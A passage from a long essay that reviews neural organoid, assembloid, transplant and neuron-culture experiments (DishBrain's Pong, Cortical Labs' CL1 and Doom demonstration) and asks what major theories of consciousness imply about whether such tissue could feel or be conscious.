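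Pașca says that the assembloid does not feel pain, because other brain centres would have to process the signals first. Neuroscientists call the detection and relay of harmful stimuli *nociception* and use *pain* only for the unpleasant experience. One often occurs without the other. Under general anaesthesia, nerves still carry signals from the surgeon's incision, but the patient feels nothing. In chronic pain, people can suffer long after any visible damage has healed. The somatosensory cortex seems to register mainly where a painful stimulus is and how strong it is, while regions that the assembloid lacks, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, contribute more to its unpleasantness. An outside expert adds in The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* that the model has no descending pathway, through which the brain adjusts the signals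 arriving in the spinal cord.

So a response to capsaicin is not evidence of pain. This does not rule out some other experience in the assembloid, and the theories differ on how much joining the organoids matters. Under workspace theory it matters little, because each organoid in the strip passes a single signal to the next, with no competition or broadcast.

Under IIT, the direction of the connections is crucial. Goldman describes signals travelling only from the sensory end towards the cortex. If the connections run only one way, the four organoids cannot form a single complex, and fusing them adds nothing to whatever Φ the cortical organoid had by itself. Other assembloids contain loops. *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* reports that fused thalamic and cortical organoids grow connections in both directions, and that fusions of midbrain with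 striatum, a region involved in movement and motivation, reproduce a loop between the two. Although the pain pathway sounds more disturbing, a fused thalamic and cortical organoid may therefore deserve more attention under IIT.

The thalamus and cortex also work together in attention and arousal, as *Diencephalic organoids* notes, so these pairs weaken but do not remove the objection that organoids lack a thalamus. Pașca says his assembloids represent an early phase of fetal development, so the two regions are connected, but in tissue much less mature than a fetal brain is when they normally connect.

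### Several regions and blood-vessel cells

A second missing part is the brainstem, whose absence is Jonathan Birch's main reason for doubting that current organoids are sentient. *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems* (Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cerebral organoid joined to one made of midbrain and hindbrain tissue, the regions from which the brainstem develops, and to a third made of the cells that build blood vessels. The team grew the three separately, fused them in a gel on day 20 and examined the result on day 60.

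The fused organoids contained cells with genetic markers of all three tissues. When the team pooled their gene activity with data from human tissue and sorted the cells into types, organoid cells appeared in 80% of the types. The human tissue came from Carnegie stages 12 to 16, roughly four to six weeks after fertilisation and long before the cortex has its layers. The organoids therefore have much of the cellular variety of an embryonic brain at an age when few people would expect it to be conscious.

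Firing and bursts became more frequent between days 35 and 65. Kshirsagar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the regions were working together. But the midbrain-hindbrain organoids also became more active when grown alone, and a measure of network bursts did not differ statistically significantly between the kinds of organoid. The recordings are compatible with either a single network or several neighbouring ones.

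Kshirsagar and colleagues acknowledge that the organoids lack complete networks of blood vessels and long-range nerve fibres, and that nobody has tested whether their blood–brain barrier works. Long-range fibres matter to both workspace theory and IIT because without them the regions have few ways to influence one another. The vessel cells carry no blood, but certain precursor cells appeared in the hindbrain tissue only when vessel cells were present, probably because the vessel cells released chemical signals that sustained the precursors.

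The hindbrain tissue is the most interesting part for Björn Merker's theory, but the experiment tested only which cells it contained, not whether it functioned as a brainstem. The tissue had no body whose breathing or movement it could control.

Assembloids can include non-neural tissue such as muscle. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* describes earlier work in which researchers joined cortical tissue to muscle, and the muscle twitched when they stimulated the cortical end. This is a minimal form of action, because the twitch changed nothing that the cortical tissue could detect.

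### Human cortex in newborn rats

A living animal provides an organoid with blood, senses and limbs all at once. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues, also from Pașca's laboratory, injected human cortical organoids into the somatosensory cortex of rats three to seven days old. This region receives signals from the whiskers, and its incoming connections are still forming at that age. The rats had weakened immune systems, so they did not reject the human tissue.

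Brain scans showed a graft in 81% of the rats after about two months. Over three months, the grafts grew ninefold in volume. Rat blood vessels grew into them, and rat immune cells spread through them. After seven or eight months of development, the branches of a grafted neuron were about six times as long in total as those of a dish-grown neuron of the same age. The grafted neurons also resembled neurons from children's and adults' brains much more closely in shape and electrical behaviour than the dish-grown ones did. Isolation had therefore limited the development of the dish-grown neurons.

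To test whether the grafts received sensory signals, the team bent the rats' whiskers. They had given some human neurons a light-sensitive protein so they could identify them with flashes of blue light. About 54% of these neurons fired more after the whiskers moved, a total of 13 neurons in three rats. The response peaked only after about 650 milliseconds, whereas a rat's own whisker cortex responds within tens of milliseconds. The rats were under anaesthetic. The experiment shows that touch signals reached the human tissue, but it doesn't show that any rat felt something through it.

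The best-known experiment tested whether activity in the graft could guide a rat's behaviour. The team implanted optical fibres into grafts whose human neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, then delivered five-second pulses of blue or red light. Blue light made the neurons fire and red light did not. Rats received water if they licked during blue light. On the first day they licked equally under both colours, but by day 15 eight of nine had learned to lick more during blue light. None of nine control rats did. Their grafts received the same light but lacked the protein, so the successful rats were not simply responding to the sight of the flashes.

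Revah and colleagues describe this as human neurons driving reward-seeking behaviour. The phrase is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the human tissue wanted water. The rats were thirsty, and they learned that a certain kind of activity in the graft meant water was available. Awake patients often report tingling or a touch on the skin when surgeons stimulate their somatosensory cortex, so the rats may have felt something similar. Or they may have learned to use the signal without feeling anything.

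The licking experiment is a partial reply to Croxford and Bayne's argument that nothing in an organoid uses its activity as a representation, because the rest of the rat's brain did use the organoid's activity. But if that activity represented water, it did so for the rat rather than for the organoid.

The same is true of the theories' other conditions. Within 110 days, human nerve fibres had reached the rats' auditory and motor cortex, hippocampus, striatum and thalamus, the sort of long-range wiring that a workspace needs. Signals travelled both into and out of the graft, as IIT requires. The graft had a blood supply and lay inside a body that had to keep itself alive, which meets part of Anil Seth's requirement, although the rat's own brainstem and hypothalamus regulated that body. A transplanted organoid has more of the features that each of the three kinds of theory requires than an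 isolated one does, but mostly because the rat already had them.

### Whose experience a graft could change

Nearly every theory of consciousness counts a healthy rat as conscious. It has a cortex that can broadcast information, dense two-way connections, a working brainstem and a body. Finding these features in a rat with a graft is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of a new subject. The more useful question is whether the graft changes what the rat experiences.

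Under workspace theory, a small graft in the whisker area would act as one more specialised process, and whatever it sent to the rat's workspace could become part of the rat's experience. The graft would be a second conscious subject only if it had its own workspace, and there is no evidence that it does.

IIT more readily allows for a second subject. If the human neurons affected one another strongly but exchanged only weak signals with the rat's brain, the graft could form its own complex, and there would be two subjects in one skull. Revah and colleagues found that neurons in the grafted area fired in more closely correlated bursts than neurons in ordinary rats. However, *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* reports that grafts' bursts line up with the host's slow waves under anaesthesia, which suggests that the two tissues influence each other. Neither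 finding settles whether a graft forms its own complex, because correlated firing is not the same as causal power. The grafts also lacked inhibitory neurons, and that lack alone could explain the bursts.

Transplantation at least lets researchers compare an animal's behaviour with that of untreated animals, which they cannot do with an organoid in a dish. Revah and colleagues detected no problems with movement or memory in their rats. In *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation*, mice with human grafts reacted more fearfully to a sound they had learned to associate with something unpleasant. *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a systematic review, suggests that location explains the difference, because the mice received their grafts in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in emotion. If so, the site of a graft may matter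 more to an animal's welfare than the size of the graft. The stronger fear response might mean that the mice felt more fear, or only that they remembered the sound better.

The Nuffield Council raises the possibility that a graft could cause pain or distress of a kind the species does not normally have, which researchers who know only the usual signs might miss. Grafts in the visual cortex of adult rodents respond to flashing lights and striped patterns, so responses to sensation are not limited to the whisker area. Researchers have also transplanted neural organoids into monkeys in at least one study. Monkeys' brains are larger than rodents' and develop more like ours, so human tissue might grow further and integrate more fully in them.

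### Mice with a mostly human cortex

When a graft replaces the host's cortex, it is much less safe to assume that the graft merely alters an existing subject. *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) discusses a Stanford study in which Kaganovsky and colleagues genetically engineered mice to lack about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus. A few days after birth, the team filled the space with human cortical organoids. Three months later, the grafts made up 91.9% of the cortical tissue in the seven animals measured. The grafts had also connected to the thalamus and other deep structures.

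Most workspace theorists would probably say that a mouse without a cortex is not conscious. If they are right, and transplanted human tissue began to function as a cortex, the transplant would create a conscious subject. On Merker's theory, the mouse was already conscious because its brainstem was intact, so the graft could only change its experience.

The study compared these mice with ordinary mice and with mice that lacked a cortex and received no graft, to separate the effects of the human tissue from those of lacking a mouse cortex. In a maze that tests whether an animal remembers where it has just been, mice with grafts and ordinary mice performed above chance, but mice with neither a cortex nor a graft did not. The graft seems to have restored that ability. It did not restore *trace conditioning*, in which an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap in time, and which some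 researchers treat as a sign of consciousness. Both groups without a mouse cortex did badly at it.

Mice with grafts also spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either of the other groups, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of anxiety. The graft is the most likely cause, because mice with no cortex did not behave this way. Of the findings, this one bears most directly on sentience. When the team deprived all three groups of oxygen, only the mice with human tissue developed problems with walking. This suggests that they depended on the graft, since damage to it was worse for them than having no cortex.

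Farahany and Seth think it may currently be like "nothing at all" to be one of these mice. Waves of activity cross the whole graft in about 100 milliseconds. They resemble the activity of human fetal cortex in mid-pregnancy more than the varied, less synchronised activity of a waking brain, though they might look like a broadcast. The grafts still lack the inhibitory neurons that large networks of thalamus and cortex need. Seth and others had earlier asked whether consciousness might require a brain to have a body that behaves, and he and Farahany write that these animals now meet that condition.

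They expect that mice of this kind would become conscious if the grafts had enough time to mature, assuming that ordinary mice are conscious. The idea that their experience would be human in any respect is much more speculative. The grafts contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, which rodents do not have and which researchers have linked to social and emotional life in humans and some other large-brained animals. So far, the mice have shown no ability that ordinary mice lack. The experiments ended 177 days after the organoids began to develop, when the organoids' gene activity roughly matched that of a fetus near the end of the second trimester. By one estimate, human consciousness could plausibly begin at about that point at the earliest.

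## Neurons in a dish trained on Pong

A transplanted organoid gets its senses and limbs from an animal. A computer can give neurons on a chip a crude substitute by turning events in a simulated world into electrical pulses and the neurons' firing into movement. In this *closed loop*, the neurons' activity changes the simulated world, and they receive the change as stimulation. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces such loops back to Steve Potter's group, which let cultured neurons steer a simulated animal. Thomas DeMarse and colleagues later had a culture control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

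The best-known closed-loop system is DishBrain, from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that flat cultures of human and mouse neurons improved at a simplified version of Pong within minutes. The result attracted wide press coverage, and neuroscientists argued over the word "sentience" in the title.

### How the cultures controlled the paddle

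The mouse neurons came from the cortex of embryos, and the team put about 800,000 cells on each chip. The human neurons came from stem cells, with about a million per chip, roughly as many as in a honeybee's brain. Both kinds grew in a single layer rather than in the three-dimensional shape of an organoid. The mouse cultures were ready after about ten days and the human ones after about eighty.

This version of Pong has no opponent. A ball bounces around a box, and a paddle moves up and down along one wall to return it. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area of the chip signalled where the ball was. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose as the ball approached, from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.

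Other electrodes recorded firing in two sets of "motor" areas. Every hundredth of a second, the software compared the two sets and moved the paddle up if one was more active and down if the other was. It also corrected for differences in background firing, because otherwise a culture that was more active on one side would have kept the paddle against a wall. The areas were in the same places on every chip, regardless of what had grown there. No learning algorithm interpreted the firing, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

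When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same rapid pulses for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of stronger pulses at random places and times, followed by four seconds without stimulation. The ball then started again in a random direction.

### How much they improved

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions in five groups. Each session lasted 20 minutes, and they compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen, mainly by *rally length*, the average number of hits before a miss.

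| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies lengthen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | Firing, with ball signals and feedback | 138, from 11 cultures | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | Firing, with ball signals and feedback | 101, from 9 cultures | Yes |
| Neurons at rest | Spontaneous firing, with no stimulation | 42, from 20 cultures | No |
| Chips without cells | Electrical noise in the culture medium | 80, from 6 chips | No |
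| Computer simulation | Random numbers | 38, from 3 simulations | No |

In the later period, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than all three control groups. Both also missed the first ball less often than at the start. Human neurons began worse than the mouse neurons, the empty chips and the simulation, but finished slightly ahead of the mouse neurons.

For human neurons, the statistical test gave a *t* of 10.44. Dividing that by the square root of the number of sessions gives a standardised effect of about 0.9, which researchers usually call large. This measures how consistent the improvement was rather than how well the cultures played. The human cultures also started poorly, which left them more room to improve. The calculation treats the 138 sessions as independent, but they came from only 11 cultures, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tiny p-value suggests.

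The cultures never became good players. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) analysed DishBrain recordings and found an average of 69 rallies per session. A typical rally lasted about nine seconds, excluding the eight seconds of feedback and silence after each miss. The original DishBrain team classed any rally of more than three hits as long.

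The controls make an electrical artefact an unlikely explanation for the improvement, although the team did not assign cultures to conditions at random. In pilot tests, the software had sometimes counted its own pulses as neural firing, so before the main experiment the team changed how it filtered them out. Chips without cells received the same pulses and did not improve, and neither did chips with kidney cells, which do not fire. Moving the paddle more did not help either, since the random simulation moved it the most and did no better than the other controls.

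A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses. Others received no pulses after a miss, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. A third group still received signals about the ball's position, but the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly during a session. Those with silent feedback did better than those with no feedback, but worse than those with full feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures to improve, and their activity also had to affect what they received next.

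Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start each session without whatever they had learned before.

### Why random pulses might discourage a miss

DishBrain's feedback rule came from the *free energy principle*, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the DishBrain paper. Scoring points is not in itself a reward for cultured neurons, and the experiment used no dopamine or other chemical reward. Friston starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. A fish, for example, is almost always in water and would die if it were often out of it. Any organism that survives must therefore behave as if it were avoiding states that are improbable for its kind.

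The theory measures an input's improbability by its *surprise*, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the input's probability. An input with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability one eighth carries three. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it doesn't know the true probability of everything that might happen to it. But it can calculate *free energy* from its own model of the world, and free energy is never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too.

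A system can do this by improving its model or by changing its input. Someone who feels an unexpected draught, for example, can conclude that a window is open or can close the window. In DishBrain, no model could predict the random pulses after a miss, so the only way to avoid them was to hit the ball. If the theory is right, the neurons should tend to settle into patterns of firing that return the ball. In this theory, a culture's "beliefs" and "expectations" are probabilities that its activity implicitly encodes, and they need not involve thought.

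Kagan and colleagues looked for signs of this in the firing itself. They divided each chip into 18 patches and calculated how unpredictable the firing in each patch was in every tenth of a second. If *p* is the chance of a spike, the *entropy* is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A patch that fires in half the intervals has an entropy of one bit, and a patch that fires in a tenth of them has about 0.47 bits. As the team predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. But it rose more after silent feedback, which produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues reply that the firing's entropy need not match the input's, and they call the results supportive but not conclusive.

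The feedback also differed in more than predictability. The pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit and lasted forty times as long. Rapid, regular pulses may strengthen recently active connections, while strong, irregular ones disrupt them. Kagan and colleagues suggest this as a way cells might carry out what Friston's theory describes, but it would explain the learning equally well if the theory were false. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to match the pulses in strength, rate and duration and vary only their predictability.

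### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a phrase they took from earlier work by Friston and others. DishBrain fits this definition, but arguably so does a bacterium that swims towards sugar and adjusts its sensitivity as the concentration rises. The definition leaves out pleasure and pain, which are central to sentience in the usual sense, and the Pong experiment did not test for them.

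In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists called the scientific community's negative reaction to the paper legitimate and challenged its central claim that a single layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". Judging by the developers' reply, they also considered those terms unsupported and the work oversold, complained that the paper omitted relevant earlier research, and feared that misunderstandings would distort the ethical debate.

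In that reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues denied seeking publicity. They said they had meant the word to be "deflationary", in line with research on the free energy principle, where "surprise" and "belief" also have narrow technical meanings. They pointed out that the published paper defined its terms and that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They accepted that the introduction had omitted some earlier work and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

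The critics have the better case on how the work was presented. The paper's definition of "sentience" protects a careful reader from misunderstanding it, but is less help to someone who sees only the title, where the word appears undefined. Cortical Labs has also used less restrained language. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) quotes a 2021 article in which the company called its creation "lit with the promethean fire of the human mind".

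The developers distinguish sentience, as they define it, from consciousness. In their ethics commentary *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) refer to blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see, so even a useful response to a stimulus does not prove that there is an experience.

Other critics doubted that the cultures were playing Pong at all. A blog post at The NESS (2022) called the game a metaphor, since the same pulses and firing could have driven a different picture on the screen. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the results were "super cool" but showed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Both critics questioned how much of the game, as a human spectator sees it, existed for the neurons,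 though neither denied that the cultures changed.

### Later experiments with cultures and organoids

Khajehnejad and colleagues found that during play, but not at rest, correlations between distant parts of a culture grew stronger over a session and the network became less clearly divided into separate clusters. They also compared the cultures with three standard *deep reinforcement learning* programs, which learn by trial and error using artificial neural networks. After 70 rallies, about as many as a culture played in a session, the cultures had longer rallies than the programs. The programs overtook them when given tens of thousands of rallies. The cultures adapted quickly but soon stopped improving. Because the study used DishBrain data, it does not independently confirm that the cultures learned.

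A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained organoids on a different task, the *cart-pole problem*, which involves moving a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that the organoids' performance improved significantly. An earlier version of the study, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, specifies that they were mouse organoids. A reinforcement learning program chose which electrical signals to deliver to train them. According to the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, the signals it chose worked better than random signals or none for most organoids, and proficiency exceeded 45% with continuous adaptive training. Some of the learning therefore took place in the program, but the comparison with random signals indicates that the organoids responded to the signals it had learned to choose.

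The largest search for good training conditions came from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used 26 cultures on the CL1, Cortical Labs' commercial neuron computer, to control a simulated agent that searched for food on a grid of 36 squares. A signal to the culture indicated only whether the smell was strongest ahead, to the left, or somewhere to the right or behind. Firing in three areas of the culture determined whether the agent moved forward or turned.

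The team tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as pulse strength and rate, over about 4,000 hours. It shortlisted 64 and ended with 12 that consistently produced learning. Because a few of so many combinations would look successful by chance, Zhou and colleagues repeated the best settings on different cultures, which also learned. In control tests, performance barely improved on chips without cells or when the team scrambled the links between areas of the chip and movements. With the best settings, cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as high as a baseline that replayed spontaneous firing, and 18% to 25% higher than a reinforcement learning program given the same number of steps.

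This is better evidence of learning than the original experiment, but the result depends heavily on the engineering. Most settings did not work well, and under the worst ones the match between signals and movements declined over time. Learning was clearer when the cultures had two-minute rests between short episodes, and gains appeared from the third episode onwards. Zhou and colleagues cannot rule out lingering effects of earlier stimulation. They avoid the word "memory" because their framework does not yet define it.

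Some demonstrations of a "computing" culture do not involve learning by neurons. In *reservoir computing*, as *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains, researchers send signals into a culture and train ordinary software to interpret its response. The response carries information about the input, but only the software has to learn. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes an organoid that helped to distinguish Braille letters in an open loop of this general kind. The paper cautions that the experiment did not directly test learning, so a headline saying that the organoid reads Braille would greatly overstate the result.

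### What the theories make of a trained culture

Learning from feedback is not by itself a sign of consciousness under any of the three kinds of theory. A rat's spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised if lowering it brings a shock, even after surgeons have cut the cord off from the brain, and few people think the cord feels anything. To be a candidate for consciousness, a trained culture would need some further property that the theories require.

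DishBrain does not appear to meet the requirements of workspace theory. It has one stream of input and a choice between two movements. The "sensory" and "motor" areas are labels in the software, not groups of neurons with specialised functions, and nobody has found several contents competing for access to the rest of the culture. The stronger long-distance correlations that Khajehnejad and colleagues found do not amount to a broadcast, because activity that spreads across a uniform sheet of cells does not deliver selected information to specialised processes. A flat culture could qualify only on the loosest reading of the theory, under which almost any small recurrent network might qualify.

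The game itself matters much less under IIT, where consciousness depends on how the neurons affect one another. A culture that has never played may have much the same wiring as one that has, and training would affect Φ only by changing the connections or the state of the cells. The culture's flatness is not an obstacle, since the high-scoring six-unit network in the theory's own example was a lattice. Cultured neurons form dense connections in both directions, so a permissive flag is easy to justify, at least for a small complex somewhere in the dish. Whether a large part of the culture forms one richly structured complex is unknown. The computer is unlikely to be part of such a complex, because it is connected to the cells through only a handful of electrodes, and the system would probably be easiest to divide there.

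Milford and colleagues report that Kagan and colleagues, in their ethics commentary, argued against restricting organoid research partly because there was no empirical evidence of the consciousness that IIT predicts. This argument is weak because nobody can calculate Φ for living tissue, so such evidence would be missing whether or not the tissue was conscious.

Biological views differ on whether the material or the body matters more. On John Searle's view, living neurons might have the causal powers needed for consciousness, and training does not change what they are made of. DishBrain does not meet Anil Seth's requirement that the neurons have a body to keep alive, since missing the ball does not endanger the cells. The cultures also lack a brainstem, which is central to consciousness in Björn Merker's theory.

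Closed loops weaken one argument against organoid consciousness. Croxford and Bayne emphasised that an isolated organoid has no history of sensing and acting, and that nothing in it uses its activity to represent anything. A trained culture has a short history of both, and firing near the sensory electrodes guides firing elsewhere. If this is representation, it is very limited, because the neurons may track where the next pulses will arrive but nothing suggests that they track a ball.

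### Milford, Shaw and Starke on DishBrain's successors

To avoid imposing their own theory, Milford and colleagues ask what would follow from the one that DishBrain's developers used, the free energy principle. Friston, who devised the principle, later extended it into a theory of consciousness with Mark Solms. In Solms's version, an organism feels rising uncertainty about its vital needs as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. DishBrain's developers trained the cultures by increasing their uncertainty after every miss. If the cultures were conscious in the way Solms describes, this training signal might be a mild form of suffering.

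Milford and colleagues doubt that the cultures are conscious. Solms and Friston do not think that all prediction is conscious, and a culture of a million neurons seems too simple compared with a human brain, which has nearly a hundred billion. Because of this simplicity, Milford and colleagues expect that DishBrain would score low on the perturbational complexity index, though they add that nobody would know how to interpret the score. They also find no clear evidence that DishBrain meets Thomas Metzinger's conditions for suffering, but they do not rule it out.

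Solms's theory gives less support to the idea that DishBrain suffers than Milford and colleagues suggest. His account concerns the regulation of a living body. They count the feedback pulses as information about the culture's internal state, but those pulses come from outside, through the same eight electrodes that signal the ball's position. Solms also traces feeling to the brainstem, which a cortical culture does not have. The small number of neurons is a weaker reason for doubt, since a bee has about as many.

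Their warning about its successors is more persuasive. Developers could add brainstem-type tissue or make a culture's nutrient supply depend on its score, and either change would bring it closer to what Solms describes. Milford and colleagues think a moratorium on all related research may go too far. But until there is some agreement on what consciousness is and how to measure it, they want strict limits on the number and types of neurons, how researchers use them, and how long experiments last. The limit on numbers would be the easiest to enforce, but it fits the theories least well, because they depend much more on how the neurons connect and what they regulate.

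## Commercial neuron computers and the Doom demonstration

At least two companies now give customers access to living human neurons. Cortical Labs, which built DishBrain, sells and rents a machine called the CL1. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, offers remote access to brain organoids through its Neuroplatform. In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video in which neurons on a CL1 played *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game far more complicated than Pong. But conventional software handled much more of the task than it had in DishBrain, and the tests reported so far do not show how much the cells learned.

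### What customers can buy or rent

A CL1 contains a flat culture of neurons on an array of electrodes, along with a computer and a life-support system. Cortical Labs advertises that the device keeps neurons alive for up to six months. Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports that the neurons in the *Doom* demonstration came mostly from stem cells made from the blood of the company's chief executive, Hon Weng Chong.

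Each unit can hold about 800,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, but recent experiments used fewer. Some of the cultures that Zhou and colleagues trained to search for food combined 100,000 cortical neurons with 100,000 of a type found in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Others were purely cortical, and some grew on a layer of support cells, so two customers with the same machine may be working with different tissue.

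HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* gives a price of $35,000 for one unit, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30. Customers can also rent remote access, which cost $300 a week in 2025, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. By April 2026 the price was about $2,170 a month, or $1,600 per unit for customers who rented ten for six months, as RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* reports.

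The Neuroplatform uses organoids instead of flat cultures. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes them as balls of human forebrain tissue about half a millimetre across, which can stay active for up to about 100 days. Each sits on eight electrodes, and the platform can hold 16 organoids. Users send pulses and collect recordings over the internet.

Cortical Labs has grown quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) describes 120 CL1 units in Melbourne and a rack of 20 that started running at the National University of Singapore in August 2026. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) gives 800,000 neurons per unit, while *The Biological Data Center* gives 200,000, which would total four million for the rack. The 16 million figure is probably the rack's capacity.

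*Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the company has also linked 15 CL1s, which divided tasks among themselves and performed better on learning tests. Under IIT, the cultures would most likely remain separate systems because they affect one another only through electrodes and conventional electronics. Workspace theory is more compatible with a combined system, but the cultures would have to compete to share information with all the others, and they can divide up a task without doing so.

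### How the Doom system worked

Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biological computing, connected *Doom* to the CL1 in about a week, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*. The game ran on a separate, ordinary computer. The documentation of Cole's code on Mintlify sets out a cycle that repeats ten times a second by default:

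1. Software extracts information from the game, such as the player's health and ammunition and the positions of up to five enemies. It can also use a reduced version of the picture.
2. An artificial neural network, the *encoder*, turns this information into pulses. It chooses how rapid and how strong they should be on each of eight electrodes.
3. The living neurons respond, and the CL1 counts their spikes in eight groups of electrodes.
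4. A second network, the *decoder*, turns the eight counts into a choice among 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting.
5. The game carries out the action, and the cycle begins again.

The cells also receive feedback much like DishBrain's, with unpredictable pulses after bad outcomes. A standard reinforcement learning program adjusts both the encoder and the decoder. It tries slightly different pulses and makes those that lead to higher rewards more likely. Programmers usually train a network by tracing its errors back through every step of the calculation, but that is impossible here because one of the steps is living tissue.

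In DishBrain, only the cells could change. In the *Doom* system, the encoder, the cells and the decoder could all change at once.

Smithsonian magazine reports that the neurons played Doom better than a player firing at random, but not well. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs compares them to a beginner who has never seen a computer.

### Whether the cells learned anything

Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the public notes that accompany the code, warns that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head". A policy head is the part of a network that chooses actions, so the worry is that the decoder learns what to do by itself and the neurons become irrelevant. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, applied this warning to the whole demonstration. In Cole's notes it concerns an optional, more complex decoder, and Cole suspects that random spikes from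 a simulator may have caused the problem. The video used a simpler decoder that gives each action a score:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈ + b

s₁ to s₈ are the spike counts, the w's are weights that the software learns, and b is a bias, a constant preference for the action. Cole fixed b at zero so the decoder could not favour an action without input from the cells.

Cole also built in an *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The software can replace the spike counts with zeros or with random numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent still improves, it does not need the cells. Cole reports "zero learning" in both cases but gives no figures.

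This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with every count at zero and no bias, all 54 actions score zero and the agent acts at random whether or not the cells can learn. Random numbers are a slightly better test because they average one half, which lets the decoder develop a fixed preference, such as constantly turning and shooting. However, they still carry no information about the game.

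Suppose copper wires replaced the neurons. The encoder could learn to send a pulse down the third wire whenever an enemy appeared on the left, and the decoder could learn to turn left whenever that wire carried a signal. The system would play well, and cutting the wires would ruin its performance, although the wires had learned nothing. This kind of ablation can show that information passes through the cells, but not that the cells have learned to play.

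Cole replies that neurons are not passive wires, because earlier feedback changes how they respond to the same pulse. Cole also froze the encoder and found that rewards still improved. This rules out learning by the encoder during the test, but the decoder's weights remain adjustable by default, and Cole does not mention freezing them. Scientific American reports that the hybrid system outperformed the learning algorithm alone. This suggests the cells contributed something, but even a culture that never changed might help by turning simple pulses into more varied firing patterns.

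In an outside test, Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, ran Cole's code without any living neurons. The main set of 451 episodes gave these results, on a scale where −1,000 is the lowest possible score:

| Signal sent to the decoder | Episodes scoring above −600 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 27% | −100 |
| Replaced with random numbers | 7% | −330 |
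| Replaced with zeros | 8% | −380 |

The agent killed no enemies in any condition, and the results varied greatly with the random starting conditions. Buntz concludes that the decoder was not simply ignoring its input, but acknowledges that only a test with a live culture could show whether neurons learn.

Even the first conclusion is doubtful. Buntz does not say where the "intact" signal came from, but Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components* says that the company's simulator produces synthetic random spikes by default. If Buntz used that default, the intact signal contained no more information about the game than the random numbers, and the difference in scores must have some other cause.

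A better experiment would freeze both the encoder and the decoder and continue the feedback, so that only the cells could improve. Zhou and colleagues did this in their simpler food-searching task. With the best 1% of settings, the share of correct moves rose from 39% to 53% over five episodes, compared with 33% for guessing. Without cells, it stayed at about 10% or below. They picked those settings for their high scores, which probably exaggerates the rise, but the design is much stronger than the *Doom* design. Another experiment could replace the culture with a recording of how it first responded to each kind of pulse. If the software then learned just as quickly, changes in the living cells would have added nothing.

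### Organoids and Braille

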